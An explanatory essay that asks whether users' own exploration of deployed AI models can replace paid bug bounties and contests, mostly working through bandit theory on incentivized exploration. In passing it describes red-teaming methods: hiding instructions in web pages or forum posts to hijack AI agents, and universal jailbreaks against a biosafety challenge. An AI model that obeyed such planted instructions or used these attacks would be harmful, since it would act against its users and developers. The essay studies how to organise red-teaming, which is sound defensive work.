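# Can users' own learning replace paid bounties in crowd red-teaming of deployed AI models?

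## What would it mean for users' learning to replace bounties?

AI developers keep looking for failures in their models after release, and some pay outsiders to help. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays outside researchers for reporting ways people could abuse its products or be harmed by them (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company also has 1.2 billion weekly users. An enormous group of users and a small group of researchers are therefore trying things out on the same models, the users for their own purposes and the researchers in the hope of being paid.

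Users learn what a model can do by trying it on new tasks. Someone who has used a model to draft letters may next try it on a tax form, and then on a medical question. Usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show people using ChatGPT more often, and for a broader range of tasks, over time. Each new use tests the model, and the model fails some of these tests. If those failures included the ones that paid researchers look for, the company could save some or all of the bounty money. Bandit theory, the mathematics of repeated choice among uncertain options, gives a reason to think this could work, at least in part.

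### Red-teaming, crowds, bounties and prizes

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model fail or misbehave, to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to military war-gaming, where a red team thought like the enemy to expose a plan's weak points. Computer security specialists adapted it into simulated break-ins, and AI developers adopted it from them. Much of it is now automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. Inducements for human testers ranged from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

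Crowd red-teaming uses many outsiders, paid or unpaid, to test a model, instead of the developer's own staff or contractors. In the autumn of 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran such an exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to give away endings. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* and explain why using a crowd might be worthwhile. They see the aim of red-teaming as coverage, meaning a view of everything that can go wrong with a model. They respond to a critique that in-house teams fall short of this because their members are too alike and because they favour the developer's own list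 of harms over the harms that users would name.

A bounty is a payment to an outsider for a valid report of a failure. People who find nothing are not paid, and the developer decides beforehand what counts as valid. Under OpenAI's safety programme, a report that an attacker's text can hijack a user's AI agent counts only if the attack works at least half the time. A prompt that only makes the model rude does not count. The company also has a narrower, private programme for selected applicants, described in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026). It offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards, that defeats a biosafety challenge fixed in advance.

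In a prize competition, the sponsor sets the prize fund, the targets and a closing date. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes one with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it will come across during a task, such as a web page or a forum post. Because the prize fund is fixed, the sponsors pay the same amount in prizes whether fifty people enter or five thousand. Much of the searching for attacks in a large contest therefore goes unpaid, although the hope of a prize may motivate it.

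### The bandit problem

Theorists model this kind of searching as a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options of unknown value where the chooser sees only the result of the option chosen. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each option is called an arm, and each try of it is a pull.

Suppose a user has 100 contracts to summarise with an AI model and knows two ways of asking for a summary. Way A has a long record and gives a usable summary 60% of the time. Way B is new, and the user thinks it is equally likely to work 90% of the time or 10% of the time, so its expected rate is 50%. Choosing A is exploitation, because A currently looks better. Choosing B is exploration, and it lowers the chance of a usable summary on the first contract from 60% to 50%.

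A myopic agent, who counts only the reward of the present choice, uses A for all 100 contracts and never finds out about B. A long-lived agent chooses many times and so benefits from what it learned in earlier tries. Suppose a long-lived user tries B on the first contract, with an even chance that it works. If it works, the probability that B is the good method rises to nine in ten and its expected rate to 82%, so using B for the other 99 contracts should give about 22 more usable summaries than A would. If it fails, the user goes back to A and has lost very little. In expectation, trying B once loses 0.1 summaries on the first contract and gains nearly 11 on the rest, so nobody needs to pay this user to explore. Even with only two contracts, trying B first would be slightly better than using A for both, with an expected gain of 0.11 on the second contract against a loss of 0.10 on the first.

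Now suppose the developer also wants to know how good B is. In economic terms, the developer is the principal, who wants the information, and the users or testers are the agents, who make the choices. In these models only the agents pull the arms. The principal watches, and it can attach a bonus to an arm to get an agent to pull it. The myopic user would need a bonus worth at least a tenth of a summary to try B once. The long-lived user tries B without a bonus, so the principal learns the result from a free pull.

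### The claim

People who use something repeatedly and want to get the most out of it try the alternatives for their own benefit. A sponsor who can see what they try and how it turns out learns from their attempts without paying. The sponsor only needs to pay people to try options they would otherwise ignore or give up on too soon. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this in which the sponsor's total payments can fall to almost nothing once enough learning agents take part.

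Their motivating example is a company that can make several products and wants to know which would suit its market best. It lets a group of people try the products for a while. At first they sample the whole range, as the company wants, but then each person settles on a favourite and the company stops getting information about the other products.

A simulation with two agents and three arms shows what can go wrong at that point. The arms are worth 0.89, 0.47 and 0.01 to one agent, and 0.01, 0.47 and 0.89 to the other. The middle arm has the highest average value, 0.47 against 0.45 for each of the others, but is neither agent's favourite. A principal who only watched identified it as the best arm 53% of the time, while one who could also pay bonuses always did. Most of the bonuses went on pulls of the middle arm. The principal paid nothing for pulls of each agent's favourite, because the agents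 were already pulling those arms.

A developer that red-teams its model has a somewhat different aim from this company, because it wants to find the arms that fail rather than the best one. The proof by Shi and colleagues also assumes idealised agents whose every result the principal can see. Only measurement can show what real crowds and bounty hunters find, and no study so far seems to have tested the theorem on AI red-teaming. Any conclusion about bounties that relies on the theorem is therefore an inference for now.

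### Three meanings of "replace"

In the strongest sense, replacing bounties means paying nobody, because the developer can learn everything it needs to know by watching its users. This claim is false if there is even one important kind of failure that users never run into. OpenAI's biosafety challenge seems to target such a failure, since it is hard to see what ordinary users would gain, for their own purposes, from spending a week trying to defeat it.

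A more modest reading is that the developer pays less for the same coverage, because users find some of the problems that bounty hunters would otherwise have found. To test this, one has to compare the cost of getting the same findings. A smaller bounty budget is not evidence by itself, because a developer can also save money by finding less.

Or the developer might rely on users for the failures they come across in ordinary use and pay bounties only for the rest. Users' learning could then replace some bounties without lowering the total bill, because the failures left over may be the expensive ones. There is some sign that they are getting more expensive. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan, told Kahn that when the firm opened its contest platform in 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded models within about a day. Developers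 have since made their models much more robust, and attacks on AI agents take more technical skill to set up. As a result, according to Fredrikson, fewer people are both able and willing to do the work. Gray Swan sells red-teaming, so it has some interest in saying this, but the account is plausible.

These readings need separate tests, because evidence for one is not always evidence for another. If users found nine tenths of all failures but missed the most dangerous ones, the developer could safely pay less in bounties but not stop paying them altogether.

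### What a bounty pays for

A developer that pays a bounty buys three things together: searching, directing and reporting. Searching means that somebody spends hours trying things. Directing means that they search where the developer wants them to, not wherever they would have looked anyway. Reporting means that they tell the developer what happened in enough detail to act on.

The price of a report has to cover both finding a failure and writing it up, and finding it can take much longer. Suppose a tester values an hour at $50, needs 40 hours on average to find one valid failure, and takes two more to write it up. A bounty of less than $2,100 is then not worth pursuing. A user who finds the same failure during ordinary work has spent the search time for other reasons, so at the same hourly rate, anything over $100 would repay the write-up. If the developer wants failures of a kind that this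 user would never meet, the bounty must cover the 40 hours of searching again. Users' own exploration can therefore remove the cost of searching, but only for failures that their interests lead them to.

Even enthusiasts will do only so much red-teaming, including when they can win prize money, as they can at Gray Swan. Its community grew to about 15,000 people, counted by membership of its chat channel, and has not shrunk. But Fredrikson told Kahn that keeping them engaged had taken a lot of work and that their number would otherwise "definitely" be falling.

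A developer can direct testers with instructions as well as money, and Feffer and colleagues argue that the instructions for an exercise limit which harms it can reveal. In 22,500 simulated attacks where they varied only the instructions, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the risk very broadly or very specifically than when the wording fell in between. However, the attackers were language models, and the simulations measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of failure they uncovered. Instructions also reach only people who have agreed to take part, so ordinary users don't read them.

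OpenAI already prices these parts separately, to some extent, in its rewards for ordinary security flaws in its software, as distinct from misbehaviour by its models. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, lists the additions the company made in November 2026. A five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to researchers on the higher tiers, in effect paying them to keep searching. Short campaigns have their own bonus pools for testing newly launched features, which direct researchers to those features. High-quality reports earn a multiple of the basic bounty, because a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps engineers isolate and fix it.

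In the model of Shi and colleagues, agents do much of the searching unpaid because they are learning for themselves, and the principal uses bonuses to direct them. The model assumes that the principal sees which arm each agent pulled and what reward it produced, so agents don't have to report anything. A developer can't observe its users this way. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot may rephrase the question or do the job by hand without telling anyone.

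## Why do people who look only at the present choice have to be paid or persuaded to explore?

The agents in Shi and colleagues' model explore without pay because they expect to choose again. When an agent chooses once and leaves, only later agents benefit from the information that choice produces. Research on incentivized exploration is about how a principal can get such agents to explore. One branch covers payments, and the other covers recommendations from a principal who knows more than the agents.

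Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of either 0.2 or 1.0, with equal chance, and arm 2 gives either 0 or 1, also with equal chance. Each arm's reward is drawn once at the start and never changes, so one pull reveals it. Before any pulls, arm 1's expected reward is 0.6 and arm 2's is 0.5, so the first agent picks arm 1. If everyone can see the result, a reward of 0.2 makes the second agent switch to arm 2. After a reward of 1.0, the second agent and everyone who follows stay with arm 1, and nobody learns arm 2's reward.

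The agents lose nothing by this, because no payoff beats 1.0. But a principal that wants to know whether arm 2 fails, as an AI developer might, never finds out. With other payoffs, the agents lose too. If arm 1 were certain to yield 0.7, every agent would choose it, even though arm 2 has an even chance of yielding 1.

Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, proves a general version of this for rewards between 0 and 1, including rewards that vary from pull to pull. If myopic agents see the whole history, the probability that none of them ever tries arm 2 is at least arm 1's initial lead in expected reward. The proof uses the fact that new results may raise or lower this lead, but its average across all possible outcomes stays equal to its initial value. An agent first chooses arm 2 only when the lead has fallen to zero or below, so the cases where nobody ever chooses it must contribute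 at least the whole of that average. Since the lead can never exceed 1, the probability of those cases must be at least the initial lead. In the example, the lead is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at least 10%, while the actual rate is 50%.

### Paying for exploration

*Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) studies a principal who pays agents to explore. Agents arrive one at a time, and each pulls one arm. Everyone sees all past results and so agrees on each arm's expected reward. The principal offers a bonus for each arm, and the agent picks the arm with the highest sum of expected reward and bonus. To get a particular arm pulled, the principal has to make up the difference between its expected reward and that of the arm that looks best. In the example, getting arm 2 pulled costs the principal nothing after arm 1 has returned 0.2, and 0.5 after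 arm 1 has returned 1.0.

Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015) extended the model in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* and suggested bird counts as one application. Volunteers prefer places where they can reliably see birds, while the organisers want reports from places few people have visited.

The principal in this model wants the agents' total reward to be high and its own total payments to be low. Both totals give less weight to later rounds: each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Let OPT be the total reward that the principal could expect if it pulled the arms itself. Frazier and colleagues asked what share ρ of OPT the principal can guarantee, whatever the arms are like, if its expected payments may not exceed a share b of OPT. The principal can do it if

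√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ

and cannot if the left side is smaller than the right. The term 1 − ρ is the share of the reward that the principal gives up, so the formula gives the rate at which money can make up for lost reward. With γ = 0.9 it works out as follows.

| Share of OPT guaranteed | Payments needed, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 10% | none |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 100% | 90% |

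The first payments improve the guarantee the most. Raising it from 10% to 50% costs 6% of OPT, whereas raising it from 90% to 100% costs 50% of OPT. These figures must hold for every possible set of arms, including the worst case, so a principal facing an easier problem could pay much less.

Simple policies achieve the bound. In each round, the principal leaves the agent alone with some fixed probability and otherwise pays it to pull the arm that a far-sighted planner would choose. Leaving some agents alone saves money but slows the planner's learning, much as caring less about the future would. The proof therefore depends on how much a less patient planner can lose.

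A bonus in this model rewards the attempt regardless of its result, unlike a bounty, so the principal must be able to see which arm the agent pulled. Han and colleagues show that payments based only on the agent's reward cannot get agents to pull the arms that the planner would choose. A bounty hunter's report partly solves this problem because it describes the attack, but the developer doesn't learn about failed attempts.

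### Persuading by recommendation

Now suppose that only the principal sees the first agent's reward. The second agent knows the odds but not the result. Before the game starts, the principal announces that it will recommend arm 2 whenever arm 1 has yielded 0.2, and with probability q when arm 1 has yielded 1.0.

Take q = 0.6 and imagine 100 repetitions. Arm 1 pays 0.2 in about 50 of them, and the principal recommends arm 2 every time. Arm 1 pays 1.0 in the other 50, and the principal recommends arm 2 in 30 of those. A second agent who hears "arm 2" is in one of these 80 cases and cannot tell which. In 50 of them, obeying gains 0.3 on average, because arm 2 is worth 0.5 and arm 1 only 0.2. In the other 30, obeying loses 0.5. The gains and losses both come to 15, so the agent has no reason to disobey. In general, the agent obeys if

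0.5 × 0.3 ≥ 0.5 × q × 0.5

which allows q to be as high as 0.6. An agent who hears "arm 1" can infer that it paid 1.0 and is glad to take it. The second agent therefore tries arm 2 in 80% of cases without any payment, compared with 50% when the history is public. By a theorem in Slivkins, no other way of releasing the information could do better than 80%. (Slivkins assumes that undecided agents take arm 1, so that q has to stay just below 0.6.)

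With a public history, the principal could reach the same 80% by paying a bonus of 0.5 in 30 of the 100 repetitions, at a total cost of 15. Persuasion saves that money but leaves the second agent worse off. An agent who could see the history would earn 0.75 on average, by taking arm 2 after a 0.2 and arm 1 after a 1.0. The persuaded agent earns 0.60, so the loss over 100 repetitions is 15, the same amount the principal saves. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, describe such schemes as fair because agents can ignore the advice and so never expect to do worse than without it. That is true, but agents would do better still if the principal told them what it knew.

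Secrecy also lowers the payments needed. Getting the second agent to try arm 2 every time costs 25 in bonuses over 100 repetitions if the history is public. If the principal hides the first result, the second agent still thinks that arm 1 is worth 0.6 and arm 2 is worth 0.5, so a bonus of 0.1 is always enough and the total cost falls to 10.

The example is close to the main case, two arms with fixed payoffs, that Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) solved in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*. They found the best disclosure rule for a planner who wants to maximize the agents' total reward. According to Microsoft's summary of a talk on this work, as the number of agents grows, the agents do as well as they would under a planner who could give orders.

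The condition that the second agent must be willing to obey has a general form, called Bayesian incentive compatibility. Write μᵢ for the average reward of arm i, and Iₜ for the arm that the principal recommends to agent t. A recommendation rule is Bayesian incentive-compatible if, for every agent t, every arm i that the rule might recommend and every other arm j,

E[μᵢ | Iₜ = i, earlier agents obeyed] ≥ E[μⱼ | Iₜ = i, earlier agents obeyed].

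Here E[… | …] is the average the agent expects, given the agent's prior and what the recommendation reveals. In other words, an agent who hears "arm i" and considers why the principal might have recommended it still expects no other arm to be better.

### Hidden exploration

Real results are noisy, and a principal usually needs many of them. Mansour and colleagues get them by hiding a little exploration among a lot of good advice. With two arms, their basic algorithm works like this:

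1. The principal recommends arm 1 to a first group of agents, who accept because it looks better.
2. From their results, the principal works out which arm now has the higher expected reward. This becomes its standard recommendation.
3. It divides later agents into phases of L agents each. In every phase it picks one agent at random and recommends arm 2, whatever the results have been.
4. It gives the other L − 1 agents the standard recommendation.

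Each phase yields at least one result from arm 2. An agent who is recommended arm 2 might have been picked to explore, or arm 2 might have become the standard recommendation for everyone in the phase. The larger the phase, the smaller the chance that the agent is the one exploring, so in a large enough phase, following the recommendation is worthwhile.

How large L must be depends on the prior. It must be at least 1 + A/B, where A is arm 1's initial lead and B is the average amount by which arm 2 moves ahead once the principal has seen arm 1's results, counting cases where it stays behind as zero. In the example, the lead is 0.1 and arm 2 moves ahead by 0.3 half the time, so L must be at least 1 + 0.1/0.15, or about 1.67, and phases of two agents are enough. This agrees with the earlier calculation, because exploring with one agent in two means q = 0.5, which is within the limit of 0.6.

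If everyone is instead nearly sure arm 1 is good, and gives it only a one in a hundred chance of yielding 0.2, the same formula requires phases of 165 agents. If arm 1 could never yield less than 0.5, no phase would be long enough, because nothing the principal might have seen could make arm 2 look better.

Once the principal has its first data, it can use the hidden slots to run any bandit algorithm. Its goal can also differ from the agents'. Mansour and colleagues mention a planner who wants to identify the worst options in order to remove them later, for example through legislation. Agents would not normally spend time on bad options, but hidden exploration can get them to test these in detail. A developer looking for its model's failures is in a similar position to this planner.

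### What persuasion depends on

The standard model assumes that the principal and the agents share a known prior. Suppose instead that the second agent in the example thinks arm 1 had only a one in four chance of paying 0.2. With q = 0.6, that agent's expected loss from obeying (0.225) is larger than the expected gain (0.075), so the agent takes arm 1. Mansour and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only rough knowledge of the prior, but priors that differ widely or are unknown raise further problems.

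Agents must also believe that the principal will keep to its announced rule. A principal that wants data on arm 2 has a reason to break the rule by recommending arm 2 every time arm 1 has yielded 1.0. The recommendation would then carry no information, so an agent who suspected this would rely on the prior and choose arm 1.

The principal must also hide the history. If the first agent tells the second that arm 1 gave a reward of 1.0, the principal must again pay a bonus of 0.5. Medical trials, one of the applications that Mansour and colleagues propose, suit this requirement unusually well because their organisers already keep interim results secret to protect the statistics. Even the timing of a policy change can reveal information. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, show that a principal should fix in advance when its initial data collection will end.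 If it stopped as soon as it had enough data, agents might be able to infer the results from the date.

People may resist for reasons the model leaves out. Slivkins mentions that they may dislike being singled out for exploration, or be reluctant to follow advice without evidence. One alternative is to show each agent the results of a chosen group of earlier agents. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) reports that the known guarantees for that method get much worse as the number of arms grows.

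Persuasion is thus a second way to avoid paying, besides relying on the free pulls of long-lived agents. It can work even on an agent who may never choose again, because the agent obeys on the strength of what the principal seems to know. A developer could therefore try persuasion on people who use a feature only once, for instance by suggesting tasks, but it would have to withhold what it knew about how well the model does those tasks. If the model might do harm on a suggested task, users would have good reason to object if they learned why the developer had suggested it.

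### The cost of the first data

Hidden exploration is slowest at the start, when the principal knows little more than the agents do. Sellke and Slivkins asked how much of the slowdown from having to persuade agents comes from this early stage. They studied Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses each arm with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. If the arms' values are independent under the prior, the algorithm's recommendations are incentive-compatible once the principal has enough results from every arm, so having to persuade agents causes no further slowdown after that point.

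The number of results needed per arm depends on how closely matched the arms are. This is measured by the average amount by which one arm beats another, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. If the smallest such average across all pairs halves, the required number of results per arm roughly quadruples. Under mild conditions, the required number grows at most in proportion to the number of arms, and in some cases only with the logarithm of the number of arms.

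Getting those results by persuasion can take a very long time. The number of rounds typically grows polynomially with the number of arms but exponentially with the strength of the agents' beliefs, meaning how little uncertainty their priors leave. Sellke and Slivkins prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. Their own algorithm is faster than the simple version of hidden exploration because each result gives the principal more to persuade with, which lets it explore more often in the next phase. If agents know one option well and all the others are new to them, their confidence about the familiar option slows exploration much less. This seems to describe someone with one settled way of working and several untried ones. The exception no longer holds when two or more options are familiar.

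A principal can also buy the first results. Sellke and Slivkins imagine a restaurant platform that charges each new restaurant an entry fee and uses the money to subsidise its first diners. Kalvit and colleagues also allow a principal to pay for its initial data, and the amount they require does not depend on how many agents come later. Such a principal would pay only at the start and then rely on persuasion. Bounties for testing a new model could likewise make later unpaid testing possible, provided the developer kept the early results to itself.

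Much of this work treats options as unrelated, but they are often similar, so trying one gives information about others. The linear model accounts for this by describing each option with a list of d numbers, called features. Each feature has an unknown weight that is the same for all options, and an option's average reward is the weighted sum of its features. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) showed that Thompson sampling can still be incentive-compatible in this model after enough initial data, but in some cases the time needed to gather that data grows exponentially with d.

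*Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) traces the problem to the shape of the set of options. In the problem cases, the set has corners, and the option that looks best at the start sits at one of them, so a little new information doesn't change anyone's choice. If the options instead fill a smooth ball in d dimensions, even a slight change in beliefs changes which option looks best.

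Their algorithm first finds a recommendation that agents will accept and that leans a tiny distance ε in an unexplored direction. The results give a little information about that direction, enough to justify a recommendation that leans twice as far. The next leans 4ε, then 8ε, and so on. Even if the first lean is only a millionth of the full distance, 20 doublings cover it. The total time then grows only polynomially in d.

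The proof covers only the smooth ball, though Schiffer and Sellke expect it to extend to other smooth shapes. A short menu of separate options has corners, so a principal offering such a menu may still face the exponential delay. The principal can sometimes avoid the delay by paying for the first data, where regulation and ethics allow.

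## How can people who learn for themselves make exploration free?

Shi and colleagues study agents who stay for T rounds and want the highest total reward. The principal pays bonuses and hides no information, so the work belongs to the payment branch. The model is also not Bayesian, so nobody needs a prior, and the guarantees hold whatever the arms' true averages are.

Each of M agents faces the same K arms. In every round, each agent pulls one arm and gets a reward between 0 and 1. An arm's average reward may differ from agent to agent. The agents don't share results, but the principal sees every pull and every reward. It wants to find the arm with the highest average reward over all agents, with an error probability of at most δ.

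The difficulty depends on two gaps. An arm's local gap for an agent is how much worse it is than that agent's best arm. Its global gap is how much worse it is, averaged over all agents, than the arm with the best average. In the simulation with two agents and opposite tastes, the middle arm had the best average but a local gap of 0.42 for both agents. The other two arms had global gaps of only 0.02. This example is difficult in both ways, because a large local gap discourages agents from choosing an arm and a small global gap means the principal needs a lot of data.

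The agents and the principal also want different things from the same pulls. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, give the example of a company that has several versions of its website. The company can keep switching between versions, trying to make as many sales as possible while it learns. Or it can run a test phase, accept some lost sales, and then use the winner for a much bigger audience. The agents here behave like the company trying to maximize sales while it learns, while the principal is running a test.

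### Why a good learner keeps trying worse options

A learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not always pulling the best arm. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that a learner cannot keep its regret low by settling on a favourite and ignoring the rest. If its regret is to stay low on every possible set of arms, then for large T it must pull each inferior arm at least about

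ln T / KL

times on average. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferior arm and the best one. It measures how much evidence a single pull of the inferior arm gives, on average, that this arm is not in fact as good as the best.

If one method of using a tool works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, the divergence between them is about 0.02, so a good learner tries the worse method about 560 times over 100,000 rounds. It would try a method that works 10% of the time only about 21 times. Over a million rounds, it would try the 50% method only about 110 more times than over 100,000.

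Kaufmann and Garivier give a short proof that compares this world with a second one, identical except that the 50% method works slightly more than 60% of the time. A good learner in the second world must use that method in most rounds, and it can tell which world it is in only by trying the method. If it gave up after a few bad results, it would sometimes do the same in the second world and then lose reward in almost every later round. Keeping regret low there requires the chance of this mistake to shrink almost as fast as 1/T, which takes about ln T of evidence in total. Dividing that total by the evidence from each try gives the formula.

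The condition about every possible set of arms is essential. Someone who always uses the same method never explores, yet has no regret if that method happens to be the best. The theorem excludes such people because they would do badly if their method were a poor one. Lai and Robbins also constructed learning rules that pull inferior arms no more often than the formula requires, at least when T is large. A principal therefore can't count on a very good learner to explore more than that.

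In their analysis of costs, Shi and colleagues assume that agents use a standard method called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In round t, a UCB agent gives each arm a score, which is the arm's average reward so far plus

√(α ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm and α sets how adventurous the agent is. The agent then pulls the arm with the highest score. The added amount is large for arms with few pulls, and it grows slowly while an arm goes unused, so the agent eventually comes back to it.

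This gives a rough count of the free pulls. The agent keeps returning to an arm with local gap Δ until the added amount no longer makes up for the gap, after about α ln t / Δ² pulls. With α = 2, an agent pulls an arm about 541 times in 50,000 rounds if the local gap is 0.2, and about 87 times if it is 0.5. A developer looking for failures would thus see users drop the least successful uses soonest. That may not matter much if a use fails nearly every time, since a few tries are enough to show it.

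Both formulas can overstate what a principal will see. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) shows that logarithmic growth describes only the last phase of learning. At first, a learner pulls all arms about equally often because it can't yet tell them apart. In applications with many arms, it may never reach the last phase. In the paper's example, six arms succeed between 0.5% and 5% of the time, and a good algorithm's regret stays far below the supposed lower bound unless T is extremely large.

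Shi and colleagues therefore needed a new result about UCB that holds with high probability over a limited number of rounds. This result guarantees far fewer free pulls than the rough count because it replaces the factor α with (√α − √1.5)²/4, which is about 0.009 when α = 2. For a local gap of 0.2, it guarantees two or three pulls instead of 541. Agents will usually make many more than this, but the proof can use only the guaranteed number.

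Over long runs, a good learner is an inefficient source of data for someone else, even with one agent and no difference in tastes. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) proved in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that the lower the regret a strategy guarantees, the larger the error that can remain when someone uses its results to pick the best arm. The expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds if the learner tries all arms equally often, but at best like a power of that number if the learner keeps its regret logarithmic. Over short and moderate runs, they found that some low-regret strategies did better than equal sampling.

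### Watching first and paying later

In Shi and colleagues' algorithm, the principal pays nothing during the first half of the horizon and records what the agents try and how it turns out. If it paid from the start, it would pay for many pulls that the agents were about to make anyway.

A principal who waits for half the horizon before paying gets nearly all the free pulls, because their number grows with the logarithm of time. When T is 100,000, the agents have made about 94% of their free pulls of inferior arms by the halfway point, and the principal still has 50,000 rounds to buy whatever is missing.

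At that point the principal combines the agents' results to estimate each arm's average over all agents, with a margin of error. If the margins are too wide to tell which arm is best, it repeatedly finds the arm-agent pair that contributes the most uncertainty, offers that agent a bonus for pulling that arm, and updates its estimates until one arm is clearly ahead.

The bonus is always 1, the highest reward any arm can give. An agent who turns down a bonus never gets another offer, a rule that Shi and colleagues call "Take-or-Ban". The principal doesn't have to work out how much less each agent values an arm than their favourite, as it would if it paid only that difference, but it overpays for many pulls.

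Under this rule, an agent never gains by refusing. The bonus alone is worth at least as much as any unpaid pull. An agent that would rather spend the round learning about another arm can take the bonus and follow the same plan one round late. It loses only the last round of the plan, which is worth at most 1, and the bonus makes up for that loss. It also gets the reward from the paid pull and stays eligible for more bonuses.

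The ban deters refusals, but an agent who knew the algorithm could still explore less in the first half so that the principal would have more exploration to buy in the second. The cost analysis leaves this out because it assumes that agents follow UCB whenever nobody is paying them.

### What the bonuses cost

Shi and colleagues prove that the principal finds the right arm with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the horizon is long enough for the pulls it has to buy. They also give an upper bound on the total payments when agents use UCB. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is the sum, over all arms and all agents, of

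ln(KT/δ) / (MΔₖ²) + ln ln(KT/δ) / Δₖ² − α ln(T/2) / Δₖₘ²,

counting negative values as zero. Δₖ is the global gap of arm k and Δₖₘ is its local gap for agent m. (For the arm that is best on average, Δₖ is its lead over the runner-up.) Because every bonus is 1, the total is also the number of paid pulls.

The amounts divided by Δₖ² are what the principal needs from each agent. Halving the global gap quadruples them, as is usual when someone has to measure a difference twice as finely. One of these amounts is also divided by M because the principal is estimating an average over agents, and the random errors in their results partly cancel out. The principal needs a certain total number of pulls, so each agent has to contribute fewer when there are more agents.

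The log-log term does not fall as M grows. The principal checks its estimates repeatedly, and the number of pulls behind them varies by agent and depends on earlier results. The proof widens the margin of error to allow for this, and the allowance grows with each added agent. The subtracted term is roughly the number of free pulls made by the halfway point. If an agent has already made enough free pulls of an arm, the principal pays that agent nothing for that arm.

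With three arms, a horizon of 100,000 rounds, δ = 0.01 and α = 2, the logarithmic expressions are 17.2, 2.85 and 21.6, the last of which includes α. If every agent has the same local gap, the bound for an arm with a global gap of 0.1 gives the following totals.

| Agents | Pulls needed from each agent | Paid pulls in total, local gap 0.2 | Paid pulls in total, local gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,145 | 1,210 | 2,120 |
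| 5 | 629 | 440 | 2,710 |
| 7 | 531 | 0 | 3,110 |
| 100 | 302 | 0 | 21,500 |
| 1,000 | 286 | 0 | 200,000 |

With a local gap of 0.2, each agent makes 541 free pulls, and seven agents are enough to bring the bound to zero. With a local gap of 0.5, each agent makes only 87 free pulls, but the principal needs at least 285 from each, however many agents there are. Each new agent therefore adds about 200 paid pulls, so adding agents never brings the bound to zero.

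The ratio of the local gap to the global gap separates the two cases. When M is very large, the arm is free only if this ratio is at most √(21.6/2.85), or about 2.8. This threshold rises slowly with the horizon T. It is about 3.5 for a billion rounds and would reach 5, the ratio in the last column, only when T is around 10²².

These figures set the constants to one, which makes the theorem look better than it is. The full proof multiplies the principal's needs by 16 and 64, with 64 applying to the log-log amount, and it uses the much smaller guarantee of free pulls. With those constants, the threshold drops from 2.8 to about 0.02. No inferior arm can meet that threshold for every agent, because an arm's local gaps are on average at least as large as its global gap. The threshold eventually rises above 1, but with α = 2 this takes a horizon with tens of thousands of digits. The proof therefore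 shows that payments can vanish with enough agents and enough time, but not that they do so over any realistic period.

An upper bound only limits what the principal might have to pay, however, so exceeding the threshold doesn't prove that payment is necessary. A large population can make bonuses unnecessary even with gaps of 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that each agent tries all three arms once at the start, as UCB agents normally do, and that the principal averages these first results. If both inferior arms trail by at least 0.1 on average, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray, 1,280 agents are enough for the arm with the highest average to be the right one with a probability of at least 99%. The principal pays nothing, while the bound with constants set to one would allow for more than 250,000 paid pulls of a single arm.

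The log-log amount is therefore better read as an artifact of this method of proof than as a law about crowds. In a large enough population, the requirement is that everyone tries every arm at least once, even if they soon abandon most of them. This is weaker than the gap-ratio requirement, but still hard to meet if there are thousands of arms, or arms that most people would never think of trying.

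### What the simulations found

Bonuses matter more when there are few agents. A principal who only watched the two agents with opposite tastes often picked the wrong arm, probably because those agents pulled the middle arm too rarely without bonuses. Over 50,000 rounds, an agent with α = 2 would pull it about 123 times. If each pull either succeeds or fails, the average of both agents' results has a typical error of about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 lead the principal has to detect. Paying for more pulls of the middle arm solves this problem.

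Shi and colleagues also simulated larger populations, with 30 arms. Once there were more than 120 agents, the principal paid no bonuses. This is the most direct support for the idea that a crowd of learners can make exploration free.

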